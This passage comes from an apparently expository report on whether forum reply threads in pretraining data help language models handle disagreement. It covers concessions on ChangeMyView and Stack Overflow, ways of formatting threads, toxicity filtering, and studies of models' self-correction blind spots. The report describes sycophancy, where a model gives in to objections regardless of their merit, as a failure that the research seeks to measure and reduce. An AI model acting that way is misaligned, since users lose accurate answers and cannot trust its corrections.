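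Posters are more likely to change their minds when more people challenge them, though each additional challenger adds less. Tan and colleagues suspected that the variety of arguments mattered more than the number of challengers. To check, they compared branches of a thread. A branch is one direct reply to the post and everything beneath it, so the people in it are mostly discussing the same argument. Among branches with two to four replies, those with a single challenger led to a delta more often than those with several. Additional challengers may add nothing new to an argument, or may disagree with each other. Weak opening arguments may also attract more people who want to fix them.

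On ChangeMyView, a second or third person backing the same point does not seem to help persuade the original poster. A model trained on these threads might therefore not learn to give in just because more people disagree with it. However, the finding is a correlation in one well-behaved forum.

### What a winning rebuttal looks like

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words. In one pair, the poster believed that drivers should choose their own speed. The first challenger listed problems for courts and insurers and called the idea "simply not realistic". The second, who got the delta, described coming up at 65 miles an hour behind someone doing 40, with barely enough time to react.

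Tan and colleagues then trained simple models to pick the winner of each pair. A model that used only the overlap in words between a reply and the original post was right in 65.1% of the 807 test pairs. One that used the words in the reply itself was right in 59.6%, and guessing would get 50%. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post, perhaps because they brought in a new angle. They were also longer and calmer and contained more links. Length did not fully explain the overlap model's accuracy, which was still about 64% after the researchers cut both opening replies in a pair to the same number of words.

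Predicting which posters would change their minds was much harder. Using only the opening post, the best model had an AUC of 0.54, meaning that it would correctly rank a poster who awarded a delta above one who did not 54% of the time. Human judges did no better than chance on a similar task. Posters who wrote "I" were somewhat easier to persuade than those who wrote "we", but such clues are too weak to be useful in practice. A developer who wants threads that contain concessions therefore has to look at the replies.

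It is less clear whether conceding a point helps. Freeborn and colleagues used language models to label the tactics in replies from 3,051 ChangeMyView discussions and estimated how each tactic was related to deltas. Conceding and compromising had the strongest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by building empathy (+0.39). The coefficients were negative for logical reasoning (−0.16), challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) and deflecting (−0.48). Musi and colleagues, in contrast, found argumentative concessions about equally often in successful and unsuccessful comments. Among the passages an expert labelled, 99 concessions came from successful comments and 130 from unsuccessful ones, which is not a statistically significant difference given how many passages came from each group.

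The two studies measured different things. Freeborn and colleagues' category includes offering a compromise and finding common ground, while Musi and colleagues looked only for a granted point next to "but", "though", "however" or "while". Freeborn and colleagues' newer result also depends on labels from a language model, which people checked only lightly. Its coefficients come from a model that combines each tactic with a language model's forecast of whether the poster would change their mind, and those forecasts scored slightly worse than the reference forecast. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. Musi and colleagues' labels are more reliable but few. Their study suggests that on a forum where everyone is expected to be charitable, "I see your point, but" may have become a routine that persuades nobody.

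How common such replies are matters more for training data. After an expert settled the closest cases, about one in seven of the crowd-labelled passages contained an argumentative concession. In this kind of reply, the writer agrees with what is right in a message and disputes the rest, much like the polite and firm answer about pasta that passes Li and colleagues' test for sycophancy. Threads may therefore contain many more examples of polite disagreement than of changed minds.

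Na and DeDeo sorted comments by kind of argument and found that those questioning whether a point was relevant were 42% less likely to earn a delta than those about causes and examples. The difference persisted across topics as varied as gun control, religion and duties to animals. A delta shows only that a comment persuaded someone, and most ChangeMyView topics have no answer key, so the difference doesn't show that arguments about causes are better. A model that learned from these threads when to yield could learn to yield to calm, concrete comments with links, whether or not they were right.

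### Corrections under Stack Overflow answers

Answers on Stack Overflow are easier to check, because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Users can write short comments under each answer, often to point out a mistake or a change in the software.

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date", and found 52,177 answers with at least one such comment. They dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since the whole discussion might then be about old software. They checked a sample by hand and found that 75% of the answers were obsolete. The false positives included comments that only predicted a feature might disappear one day.

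The researchers then studied 669 confirmed cases. In 44.8% of them, a comment supplied an updated solution. Most of the comments (78.6%) gave some evidence, such as a version number, a link or an error message, and the rest only asserted that the answer was out of date. Users later revised the obsolete answer in 20.5% of cases and added a new one in 6.3%, after an average of 118 days. Neither happened in at least 73% of cases. A corpus that leaves out the comments will therefore often include the outdated answer without the correction.

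Across the full set, 58.4% of these comments appeared within a day of the answer, which suggests that those answers were already out of date when they were posted. In one case, a commenter pointed out the problem within two minutes and the answerer fixed it. Answerers noted the problem themselves in 24.3% of cases. Some of those are public self-corrections, in which a person returns to their own answer and says it no longer holds. The 24.3% figure comes from the keyword search, so it includes false alarms.

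Readers can easily miss such comments. The site displays at most five under each answer, ranked by votes and then by age, and hides the rest behind a link. In their study of this mechanism, Zhang and colleagues found 6,523 comments containing "obsolete" or "outdate" under answers with hidden comments. The site hid 42.5% of these, compared with 40.5% of all comments under the same answers, which suggests little bias against corrections. Comments that mentioned an error or a vulnerability were slightly less likely than average to be hidden.

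The ranking fails mainly because hardly anyone votes on comments. Of all comments under answers, 87.7% had a score of zero, so age usually decided which ones readers saw. Of the hidden comments about obsolete answers, 85.5% had the same score as a displayed comment but were posted later. Zhang and colleagues judged 72.9% of a sample of hidden comments informative, compared with 75.3% of displayed ones. A minimum score, such as the one Dolma applied to Reddit, would delete at least 88% of these comments and would not reliably identify the ones that contain corrections.

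Zhang and colleagues note that Google does not index the hidden comments, and a web crawl may miss them for the same reason. The site's separate file of comments contains them all.

### Disputes on Wikipedia's talk pages

Each Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss its content. Unlike posters on ChangeMyView, editors have not invited others to change their minds, and they have to settle on one text for the article. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) collected 7,425 disputes from these pages, containing 99,907 messages. They identified when an editor had tagged an article as disputed, then looked for the matching conversation. They kept only conversations of 5 to 50 messages because longer ones were often flame wars, so the collection is somewhat more civil than talk pages as a whole.

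Editors who cannot agree may ask a volunteer to mediate. De Kock and Vlachos found only 201 disputes that had reached this stage and treated them as failed discussions. Many of the others may also have failed, because editors may not know about mediation or may just give up. When the researchers read 35 disputes and judged for themselves how constructive they were, they agreed with the label in 25.

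The disputes that stayed out of mediation contained more hedging, or language that expresses uncertainty, and more uses of the words "agree" and "right". Disputes that went to mediation contained more uses of "you" and more references to Wikipedia's policies, which some editors use against their opponents. De Kock and Vlachos suggest that people who hedge seem more willing to adjust or compromise. Threads with more hedging could give a model examples of people disagreeing without overstating their confidence.

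Automatic toxicity scores barely helped predict which disputes would fail. They scored 0.14 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.12 and a perfect model would get 1. Some messages that look rude in isolation, such as a challenge to someone's credentials, can help settle a dispute. A toxicity filter meant to remove unproductive arguments may therefore remove productive ones too.

De Kock and Vlachos also tested how much conversation structure matters. A model that averaged all the words in a dispute scored 0.24, and one that read them in order scored 0.26. When the model also knew where each message began and ended, the score rose to 0.37. This shows that the boundaries between messages hold information about how an argument will end. However, the test set contained only 46 failed disputes, and the models were small and built for a single task, so the result does not carry over directly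 to pretraining.

Adding editors' notes on their changes to the article raised the score further, to 0.40. In a dispute over the article on climate change denial, one editor asked another what "infuding" meant. The word appeared only in a note on an edit, so nobody could understand the question from the talk page alone. The second editor admitted to having no idea what word they had meant, but said the "essential point" still stood. This is a partial concession, and a corpus with the talk page but not the edit notes would contain the admission without the mistake.

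The later messages also raised a model's score, from 0.20 when it had read only the first half of each dispute to 0.29 when it had read to the end. In one example, an editor proposed a compromise in the ninth message and another accepted it in the twelfth. A pipeline that cuts off long threads or removes nested replies would keep the argument without its settlement.

A later study, *How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022), labels the tactics themselves. It ranks rebuttals from personal attacks at the bottom to refutations of the central argument at the top, on a scale adapted from Graham's hierarchy of disagreement. Wikipedia recommends that hierarchy to its editors, according to *Graham's Hierarchy of Disagreement in talk page disputes* (Bayer, 2023). De Kock and colleagues labelled 3,865 messages from 213 disputes this way and found that the labels helped predict which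 disputes would go to mediation.

Their scheme also covers moves other than rebuttals, such as asking questions and clarifying. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), which reuses the data, mentions labels for "Conceding/recanting" and "I don't know". Counting these labels would be an easy way to estimate how often people back down or admit ignorance on a site that doesn't reward them for it.

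*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) provides a comparable count for rebuttals, based on 21 threads from Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia. It reports that 33% of posts objected by giving a counterexample, which could be a similar case or a rule, and 14% by proposing an alternative. Another 8% stated disagreement without an argument, usually as a vote, and 5% stated agreement. In these threads, rebuttals with reasons were far more common than bare disagreement, but the researchers had chosen the threads because they were controversial.

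### What a model could learn from people who hold firm

Concessions are rare in these threads, and most rebuttals fail to persuade. A base model trained on intact threads would probably learn this pattern and, after an objection, give a defence a higher probability than a concession. This could make the finished model less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure (a regressive change), but also less likely to accept a good correction (a progressive one).

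How strong this lesson would be depends on how often people defend themselves in writing. The figure of one comment in 87 is not the ratio of yielding to defending, because the other 86 comments include the posters' own messages, conversations between challengers, and rebuttals that nobody answered. Tan and colleagues' data record who replied to whom, so a developer could use them to count the defences directly.

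Filtering can further reduce the share of exchanges that end in a concession. Suppose 100 exchanges end in 90 defences and 10 concessions. Concessions tend to be shorter, so a length rule might keep 45 defences but only one concession, which would raise the ratio of defences to concessions from 9:1 to 45:1. A corpus filtered like this may be worse for teaching a model to accept corrections than one with no threads, because it would contain many arguments and almost no examples of someone changing their mind.

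The ratio also doesn't measure whether people were right to hold firm, which by Shapira and colleagues' standard depends on how well supported the objection was. A developer could label this by having someone judge the rebuttal in each exchange before reading the response. Stack Overflow is the best place to start, because labelers can often tell from version numbers and error messages who was right. If people there concede mainly to comments with evidence, the threads show the behavior a developer would want a model to learn. If they concede just as often to bare assertions, adding more threads could teach the model to do the same.

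## Choosing how to write a thread as training text

A reply thread branches, but a language model reads one token after another, so a developer who keeps threads has to turn each tree into a single sequence. *Thread Reconstruction in Conversational Data using Neural Coherence Models* (2017) notes that information in a forum often does not flow in sequence as it does in a monologue. To handle this, it connects the start of each reply to the end of its parent message instead of to the comment immediately before it.

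### Four ways to flatten a tree

Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats on Dolma's Reddit text, and research on dialogue adds a fourth. The pasta thread, including Jo's story about the ski hut, shows how they differ.

The simplest format makes every message a separate document. It repeats nothing and needs no layout, but it leaves every reply orphaned, without the message it answers. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), NVIDIA's guide to building a pretraining corpus, labellers had to judge whether a document sounds like a response to something it does not mention. Ravi's rebuttal and Dana's "Fair enough" would both fit that description.

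Another format joins the replies into a dialogue and puts the opening post in a separate document. Soldaini and colleagues also limited the depth of these dialogues, so one thread could be split into several snippets. The pasta dialogue would begin with Ravi's objection, without the claim he was objecting to. If the depth limit allowed it, Dana's defence, Mei's explanation and Dana's concession would still appear in the same snippet.

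The whole tree can also go into one document, with each reply indented according to its depth. A reader finds a message's parent by looking up to the nearest message indented one step less. If a later program strips the indentation, Jo's story, which supports Dana's original claim, comes straight after Dana's "Fair enough" and seems to answer it. Long threads also cause problems. The models in Soldaini and colleagues' test could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so in longer threads they had to predict the later replies without the opening post.

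The fourth format writes out each path from the opening post to a reply that nobody answered. One path runs from Dana's post through Ravi, Dana and Mei to the concession, and the other runs from Dana's post to Jo. Each message answers the one directly above it, so the order alone shows who answered whom. But two replies to the same message never appear together, so the model cannot learn how people react when several critics object at once.

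| Format | What stands before Dana's concession | Who answered whom | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate messages | nothing | lost | none |
| Replies joined, opening post apart | the rebuttal, the defence and Mei's explanation | lost for direct replies, kept for nested ones within the depth limit | depends on the grouping |
| Whole tree | the entire argument | kept while the indentation survives | none |
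| One document per path | the entire argument | kept by the order | earlier messages, once per path |

Every joined format also has to show who is speaking. "Fair enough, I was timing the wrong thing" is a concession only if its writer made the original claim. If the developer deletes the usernames, the model may attribute it to someone else. *Data, Data Everywhere* describes a simple solution, which is to replace each Reddit username with a random string that stays the same throughout the conversation.

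A reply can also quote its parent message, as many forum programs do automatically. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) used such text from the forum Flashback. In one example, someone asks whether to cool a processor with air or water, and the reply repeats the whole question before answering it. The developers cut threads into records of at most 400 tokens, so the model usually lacked the full thread when it predicted the next message. Quoting the parent message keeps it with the reply when a thread is cut, but takes up part of a small record.

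### Dolma's format comparison

Soldaini and colleagues compared their three formats in a data ablation. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and tracked their scores on eight sets of questions, which covered school science, physical common sense, reading comprehension, everyday situations and the meaning of pronouns. The models assigned a probability to each answer on offer instead of writing their own, and the most probable answer counted as the model's choice. The format that kept messages separate scored best, and Dolma adopted it.

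The researchers guess that this may be because the artificial formatting needed to combine messages harms training, or because the combined documents contain undesirable text, such as short and repeated comments. They tested neither guess and left the search for better formats to future work.

The remedy depends on which guess is right. If the layout did the damage, a plainer one, such as a name and a colon before each message, might fix it and keep the exchanges. If the short comments did it, the developer faces a tradeoff, because deleting them would also delete many of the concessions that make joining the messages worthwhile.

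No task in the comparison measured disagreement or correction. None of the questions involves an objection to an answer the model has already given, so a model could become much better or worse at handling objections without any change in its score. The result is a reason to prefer separate messages for a small model used to answer general questions, but it gives no evidence about sycophancy, self-correction or calibration.

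In the same paper, an experiment on program code shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. A model trained without code solved none of the problems in bAbI, a reasoning test, while one trained on 5% code solved 8.8%. On a set of maths word problems, every model scored zero, even after training on the problems directly. A difference appeared only when the researchers trained the models to write their solutions as short programs. The model without code then scored 11.8%, and the one with 5% code scored 14.2%. Threads could also have a benefit that appears only on a suitable test, perhaps only after later training, or they could have no benefit. The eight general tasks could not distinguish between these possibilities.

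Soldaini and colleagues warn that decisions based on models of about a billion parameters may not apply to larger ones. A larger model might handle indentation better, for example.

### What the paths cost

Suppose an opening post of 300 tokens has three direct replies of 200 tokens each, and each direct reply has two nested replies of 100 tokens each. The tree has six paths, each with 300 + 200 + 100 = 600 tokens.

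| Messages | Copies of each in the six paths | Tokens in the tree | Tokens in the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening post | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Three direct replies | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Six nested replies | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | | 1,500 | 3,600 |

Writing out the paths makes the text 2.4 times as long and changes the mix of text the model trains on. The opening post's share of the tokens rises from 20% to 50%, while the share from nested replies, where people defend themselves or give way, falls from 40% to 17%. If a developer chose paths to teach the model about concessions, most of the training tokens would therefore come from opening posts and first replies.

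The remedy is to let the model read a message as often as necessary but compute the loss on it only once:

loss = −Σₘ log p(m | the messages above m)

The loss counts each of the ten messages in the tree once. It covers all 600 tokens of the first path. The second path shares the opening post and the first direct reply with the first, so the loss covers only the 100 tokens of its new nested reply. The four remaining paths add 300, 100, 300 and 100 tokens, for a total of 1,500. Skipping the repeats loses nothing useful, because the same tokens precede a repeated message in every copy, so the model would only be making the same predictions again.

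Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) dealt with an extreme case of this problem in *MultiTalk*. In their written dialogues, each speaker gives ten alternative replies at every turn and the conversation continues from some of them, so early messages recur exponentially more often than late ones. They made one training example for each message, with the full conversation before it, and computed the loss only on that message. They compared the result with GPT-2 models that had never trained on the dialogues, so their scores do not show how much the change in the loss helped.

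With this correction, separate messages and paths train the model on the same 1,500 tokens and differ only in the text that comes before each message. The paths still take more computation, because the model processes 3,600 tokens to train on 1,500. In principle, a developer could process the tree once and limit the context for each message to the messages above it, but that requires specialised training code.

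A simpler option is to keep one path per thread. *Data, Data Everywhere* reports keeping only the longest path to avoid duplicate text. In the worked example, this leaves 600 of the 1,500 tokens, a loss of 60%. The loss can be similar in real data. Soldaini and colleagues write that the developers of OPT, an earlier language model, reported that keeping only the longest chain of comments reduced their Reddit data by 66%.

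Choosing the longest path also affects which arguments are kept. In the pasta thread, the longest path happens to include the concession. In Tan and colleagues' ChangeMyView data, however, the longest two-person exchanges almost never ended in a delta, so a corpus of longest paths could contain an unusually large share of arguments in which nobody concedes. Picking a path at random would also discard the other branches, but it would avoid that bias.

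### Earlier models trained on conversation

Training on forum paths, with the earlier messages as context and the loss computed only on the reply, was established practice years before Dolma's comparison. *DialoGPT* (2019) describes joining all the turns of a conversation into one long text and training a chatbot based on GPT-2 to continue it. *Language Model as an Annotator* (2021), which reused the model, reports that DialoGPT was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains and gives a loss that covers only the response.

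Some general-purpose models of that period were also trained on a far larger share of conversation than Dolma contains. *GLaM* (2021) lists 174 billion tokens of conversations, with a weight of 28% in the training mixture. Its developers set the weights partly by how well each source worked in a smaller model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compiled the composition of the training data for 17 well-known models. It puts the share of dialogue, a category that covers forums, social media and other conversations, at 50% each for Google's PaLM and LaMDA and 2% for Meta's LLaMA.

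PaLM was a capable general model, and conversations made up half its training text. It is unclear what the conversations contributed, because PaLM also differed from its contemporaries in size, languages and much else. It is also unclear from the percentage whether the developers joined the messages in a thread or stored them separately.

### Dialogue made from articles

A developer can manufacture conversations instead of keeping real threads. In *DocTalk*, Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025) observe that assistants hold long conversations but train mostly on continuous prose. Their pipeline picks up to three linked Wikipedia articles and cuts them into paragraphs. A scoring model rates how naturally one paragraph would follow another as an assistant's next answer, and the pipeline uses those ratings to help order the paragraphs. A language model then writes a question that each paragraph answers.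 This produced 730,707 conversations with an average of 82 turns.

To test the data, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, a quarter of them conversational, and then briefly trained it on chats. On questions that depend on earlier turns, the model scored 0.38 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on plain Wikipedia articles instead of the conversations scored 0.34. In a small test of 73 shopping conversations, the model trained on conversations met the strictest standard for addressing what the customer wanted 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the Wikipedia model. Scores on most general tests changed little, although the score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 55% to 53%.

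Adding questions to the articles was not enough. When Lee and colleagues skipped the step that rearranges the paragraphs, the score on the first test fell to 0.27, well below the score for plain articles. Keeping only the first 30 turns of each conversation raised it to 0.40, perhaps because later turns follow each other less closely as the program uses up the remaining paragraphs. How well each turn follows from the last seems to matter more than a chat-like layout.

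These results support one part of the case for threads, that the structure of conversations in pretraining data can affect how a model later handles a conversation. Dolma's joined threads did worse on general questions, while DocTalk's dialogues helped on tests of conversation and did little harm elsewhere. The models, data and training stages were too different for the two results to contradict each other, but a developer who ran only general tests would have missed DocTalk's main benefit.

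The speakers in DocTalk never really disagree. The "assistant" recites Wikipedia and the "user" only asks questions written to fit the next paragraph, so the user never objects and the assistant never has to defend a claim or take one back. A paragraph may describe a disagreement among historians, but a model would learn about that from the plain article too. Lee and colleagues describe the corpus as mainly straightforward questions and answers, and leave misconceptions, clarifications and requests for evidence to future work. WikiDialog, an earlier corpus they used for comparison, also inserts utterances between the sentences of a document, so it has no objections from a real critic either.

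A developer could ask a language model to write the objections as well, but that model may already be sycophantic, and training on the concessions it invents could make the new model sycophantic too. Developers usually add this kind of multi-turn data later in training, where they can control it more closely.

### The case against keeping threads

People have good reasons to leave threads out of training data, since forums contain abuse, personal details and a lot of chatter. Each of these problems makes some formats less attractive than others.

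Noise is the most general complaint, and the evidence for filtering it is fairly strong. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data, then fine-tuned each one on the evaluation tasks. When they removed the 9% of a web corpus that a classifier rated lowest in quality, average performance on question answering rose by 2.5%. When they removed 54%, it was still 0.7% above the unfiltered baseline.

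However, the classifier measured resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so casual writing scores poorly. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, the labelling guide for another quality classifier reserves the top grade for well-written text with no missing punctuation. A thread full of good corrections could easily fail, especially if the classifier scores each message separately. GLaM's developers sampled web pages according to their scores but let some low-scoring ones through, to avoid building the classifier's biases into the corpus.

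One of Longpre and colleagues' experiments comes close to removing threads. They took the social sources out of The Pile, a public corpus. Average performance on question answering rose by 0.4%, and scores for generating and recognising toxic text also barely changed. But these sources made up only about 1% of the corpus, and the tests did not cover pushback. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can do without a small amount of social text on general tasks.

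Joined formats raise a privacy problem because they can put one person's job, town and illness in the same document, even though each message may reveal little on its own. Consistent pseudonyms hide the username but not those details, and people address each other by name in replies, so a program has to replace names inside the messages too. For details such as email addresses, masking is a reasonable alternative to deleting the message. Soldaini and colleagues found no effect on model performance from choices such as removing or replacing these details in web pages, which they expected because the filter affected only about 0.02% of documents.

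Longpre and colleagues removed web pages that scored above various toxicity thresholds from training data. The stricter the filter, the less toxic text the models generated, but the worse they became at recognising it. They also became worse at question answering, where average performance fell by 2.0% when the filter kept 76% of the data and by 2.7% when it kept 61%. The researchers note that the smaller amount of data could be responsible. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their quality filter removed even more text and performance improved. Each result comes from a single training run, though, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

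More recent work suggests that toxic text may not need to be removed before pretraining at all. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

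| | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The base model became more toxic, as expected, but later treatment to reduce toxicity worked better on it. The gain was small with SFT and large with DPO, while with steering it peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then declined. The 4chan posts did little damage to general language ability, since the loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.60 to 2.62.

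Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later training can isolate and suppress. As evidence, they show that a simple classifier detected toxic text from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan. The models were small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, so the 10% figure can't be used as a guide for a large corpus, and the researchers advise developers to find their own figure.

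This weakens the argument that a forum's rudeness is reason enough to exclude its reply threads. Disagreement might follow a similar pattern, with a base model that argues too much but responds better to later training. This is only an analogy, since suppressing a behaviour is simpler than teaching a model when to yield. The experiment also did not separate the effect of replies from the effect of abuse.

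A developer who still wants a toxicity filter must decide what it should remove from a joined thread. *Data, Data Everywhere* reports dropping every Reddit conversation with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, which can discard a good correction because of a few ugly messages. Deleting only the offending message leaves its replies without context. With loss masking, the developer can instead keep the insult in the text so that the replies make sense, but compute no loss on it. The model would then learn how people answer abuse without being directly trained to write it. None of these studies tried this on reply threads, and the privacy problem would remain, because a masked message stays in the corpus.

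## Testing self-correction

A test of self-correction has to separate two reasons for failure. A model that believes pasta cooks faster in the mountains won't correct that claim, no matter who made it. Another model may know that its claim is false and still not correct itself.

### The same error in two places

Tsui tells these cases apart by placing the same error either in the user's message (the "external" condition) or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues (the "internal" condition). One model explained addition and suggested trying it with counting blocks when a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same claim, it ended its turn without adding anything.

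The "blind spot" is the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors / accuracy on external errors)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers from both kinds of error equally often, and 1 means it never recovers from its own errors.

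Tsui tested 14 openly available models on three sets of errors. The table gives their average accuracy, and the last column is for a variation described below.

| Set of errors | Items | In the user's message | In the model's own answer | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths problems with planted errors | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
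| Harder maths with real errors by language models | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the school maths problems, the averages give

1 − 0.183 / 0.881 ≈ 0.79

so the models lost about four fifths of their accuracy when the error was in their own answer. Across all models and sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. None of the 14 was running as a reasoning model, a type of model that writes out long working before it answers.

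Models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Ignorance can't explain Qwen3-14B's low rate, because these questions are as simple as which letter comes after A.

Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure is specific to the test and does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use, because the models did not make the errors in the test. Tsui also collected errors that a few smaller models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these to the same models as a user's work, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors. For those they missed, it is unclear whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or didn't use it.

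Planted errors are still the better choice for comparing two models, because a model's own errors depend on its ability. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The suggested explanation is that a strong model makes few easy mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to fix. If keeping reply threads made a model more accurate, it could correct a smaller share of its own errors for the same reason.

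### What "Wait" and further training change

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's answer, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school maths problems it fell from 0.79 to

1 − 0.796 / 0.881 ≈ 0.10

So the models could correct most of these errors with only a prompt such as "Wait". "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Because every item in the test contains an error, the test cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

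Tsui looked for the cause in the data that developers use after pretraining by counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "Hold on", "No" and "However". In five ordinary sets of instruction and preference data, the median example contained none of these words, and the example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two sets of answers written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

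The difference is probably less extreme than it looks. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so any word is more likely to appear in them, and "But" or "However" often introduces a contrast without retracting anything. The count also doesn't separate the two kinds of data perfectly, since s1K-1.1, a small set made for training a reasoning model, has a median of zero too.

A tuning experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This shrank the blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on maths problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about maths, so it seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking.

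Part of that reduction comes from the model getting worse at correcting users. On the school maths problems, accuracy on internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy on external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The formula gives a blind spot of 0.35 after tuning, but it would have given 0.44 if external accuracy had stayed at 65.2%.

The Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning, provide the best evidence here for the rival explanation that later training sets these behaviours. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of internal cases, averaged over the three sets. It reached 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off but "Wait" added. The weights and the pretraining corpus were the same each time, so missing reply threads cannot explain the difference between the two modes.

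Pretraining may still matter, because "Wait" can only help a model that has learned what tends to follow the word. Tsui suspects that models learn this in pretraining, but did not test the idea.

Reasoning models generally had a blind spot near zero, and sometimes below it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a broader benchmark, also finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve their answers through repeated revision, with smaller gains each time. The 64.5% figure therefore describes models without reasoning training and doesn't apply to current reasoning models.

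### Whose error it is, and how it is presented

Chat models read a conversation through a template that labels each message as coming from the user, the model or another source, such as a tool. Tsui tested whether this label controls whether a model corrects an error. In two small models, Tsui recorded the internal activity at the end of each error and calculated the average difference between the internal condition, where the error is in the model's own message, and the external condition, where it is in the user's. Tsui then shifted the activity by that difference while the model processed its own error, to mimic the activity for an error from a user.

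Shifting the activity in this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on internal errors in the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. The shift also worked on other sets of errors, except one where the model's blind spot was already small. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so adding the word must work in some other way.

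In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the label directly. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

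In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels produced a significant increase, with the best label adding 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 86.7% when they also appeared as memory entries. In a control on one model, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so a second copy alone was not enough to produce the larger increase.

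The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. When Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, the labels made no significant difference. Their result is therefore about whether a model mentions an error, which is a different skill from getting the answer right. Each combination had only 30 tasks, and the researchers chose tasks on which the model failed to correct itself without being asked.

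They also tested whether the label had an effect beyond setting the claim apart. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly corrected the claim 16.7% of the time when it was not repeated, 40.0% when it was repeated between neutral tags, and 70.0% when the tags marked it as a memory entry. They conclude that models need a distinct object to reject, and they attribute this to instruction tuning, which they say teaches models to respond to other people's messages but not to their own reasoning. That explanation fits Tsui's word counts, but because they tested no base models, they cannot rule out that the habit starts before instruction tuning.

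A more recent result suggests that authorship may matter less than these studies imply. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. Ni showed the model a worked answer, followed by a note proposing a different one. A correct worked answer protected the model against a wrong note about equally whether Ni presented the answer as the model's own (22.3 points) or as another participant's (22.2 points).

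Worked answers also made errors harder to correct. When a note gave only the right option, the model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers if its earlier answer was hidden, but only 23.3% if its own reasoning was still in the context. When the note also explained why the option was right, the model corrected 71.4% even with that reasoning present. A model may therefore repeat a mistake partly because the context contains a complete argument for it, whoever wrote it.

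In Tsui's study, models had to find the error alone, while in Ni's they received a competing answer. Tsui notes that the original test changes the labels and the position of the error together, and therefore makes claims about "conversational role" rather than authorship. One practical response, proposed in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), is to have a model review its work in a new session, where the text arrives as outside input. The paper does not measure the blind spot directly.

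### Pretraining on errors and their corrections

All of these experiments start with a finished model. For pretraining, the closest controlled experiment is in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models from scratch on computer-generated maths word problems. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, such as the number of backpacks in a school, and the solution calculates them one by one. The arithmetic is easy but the order is hard to get right, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on.

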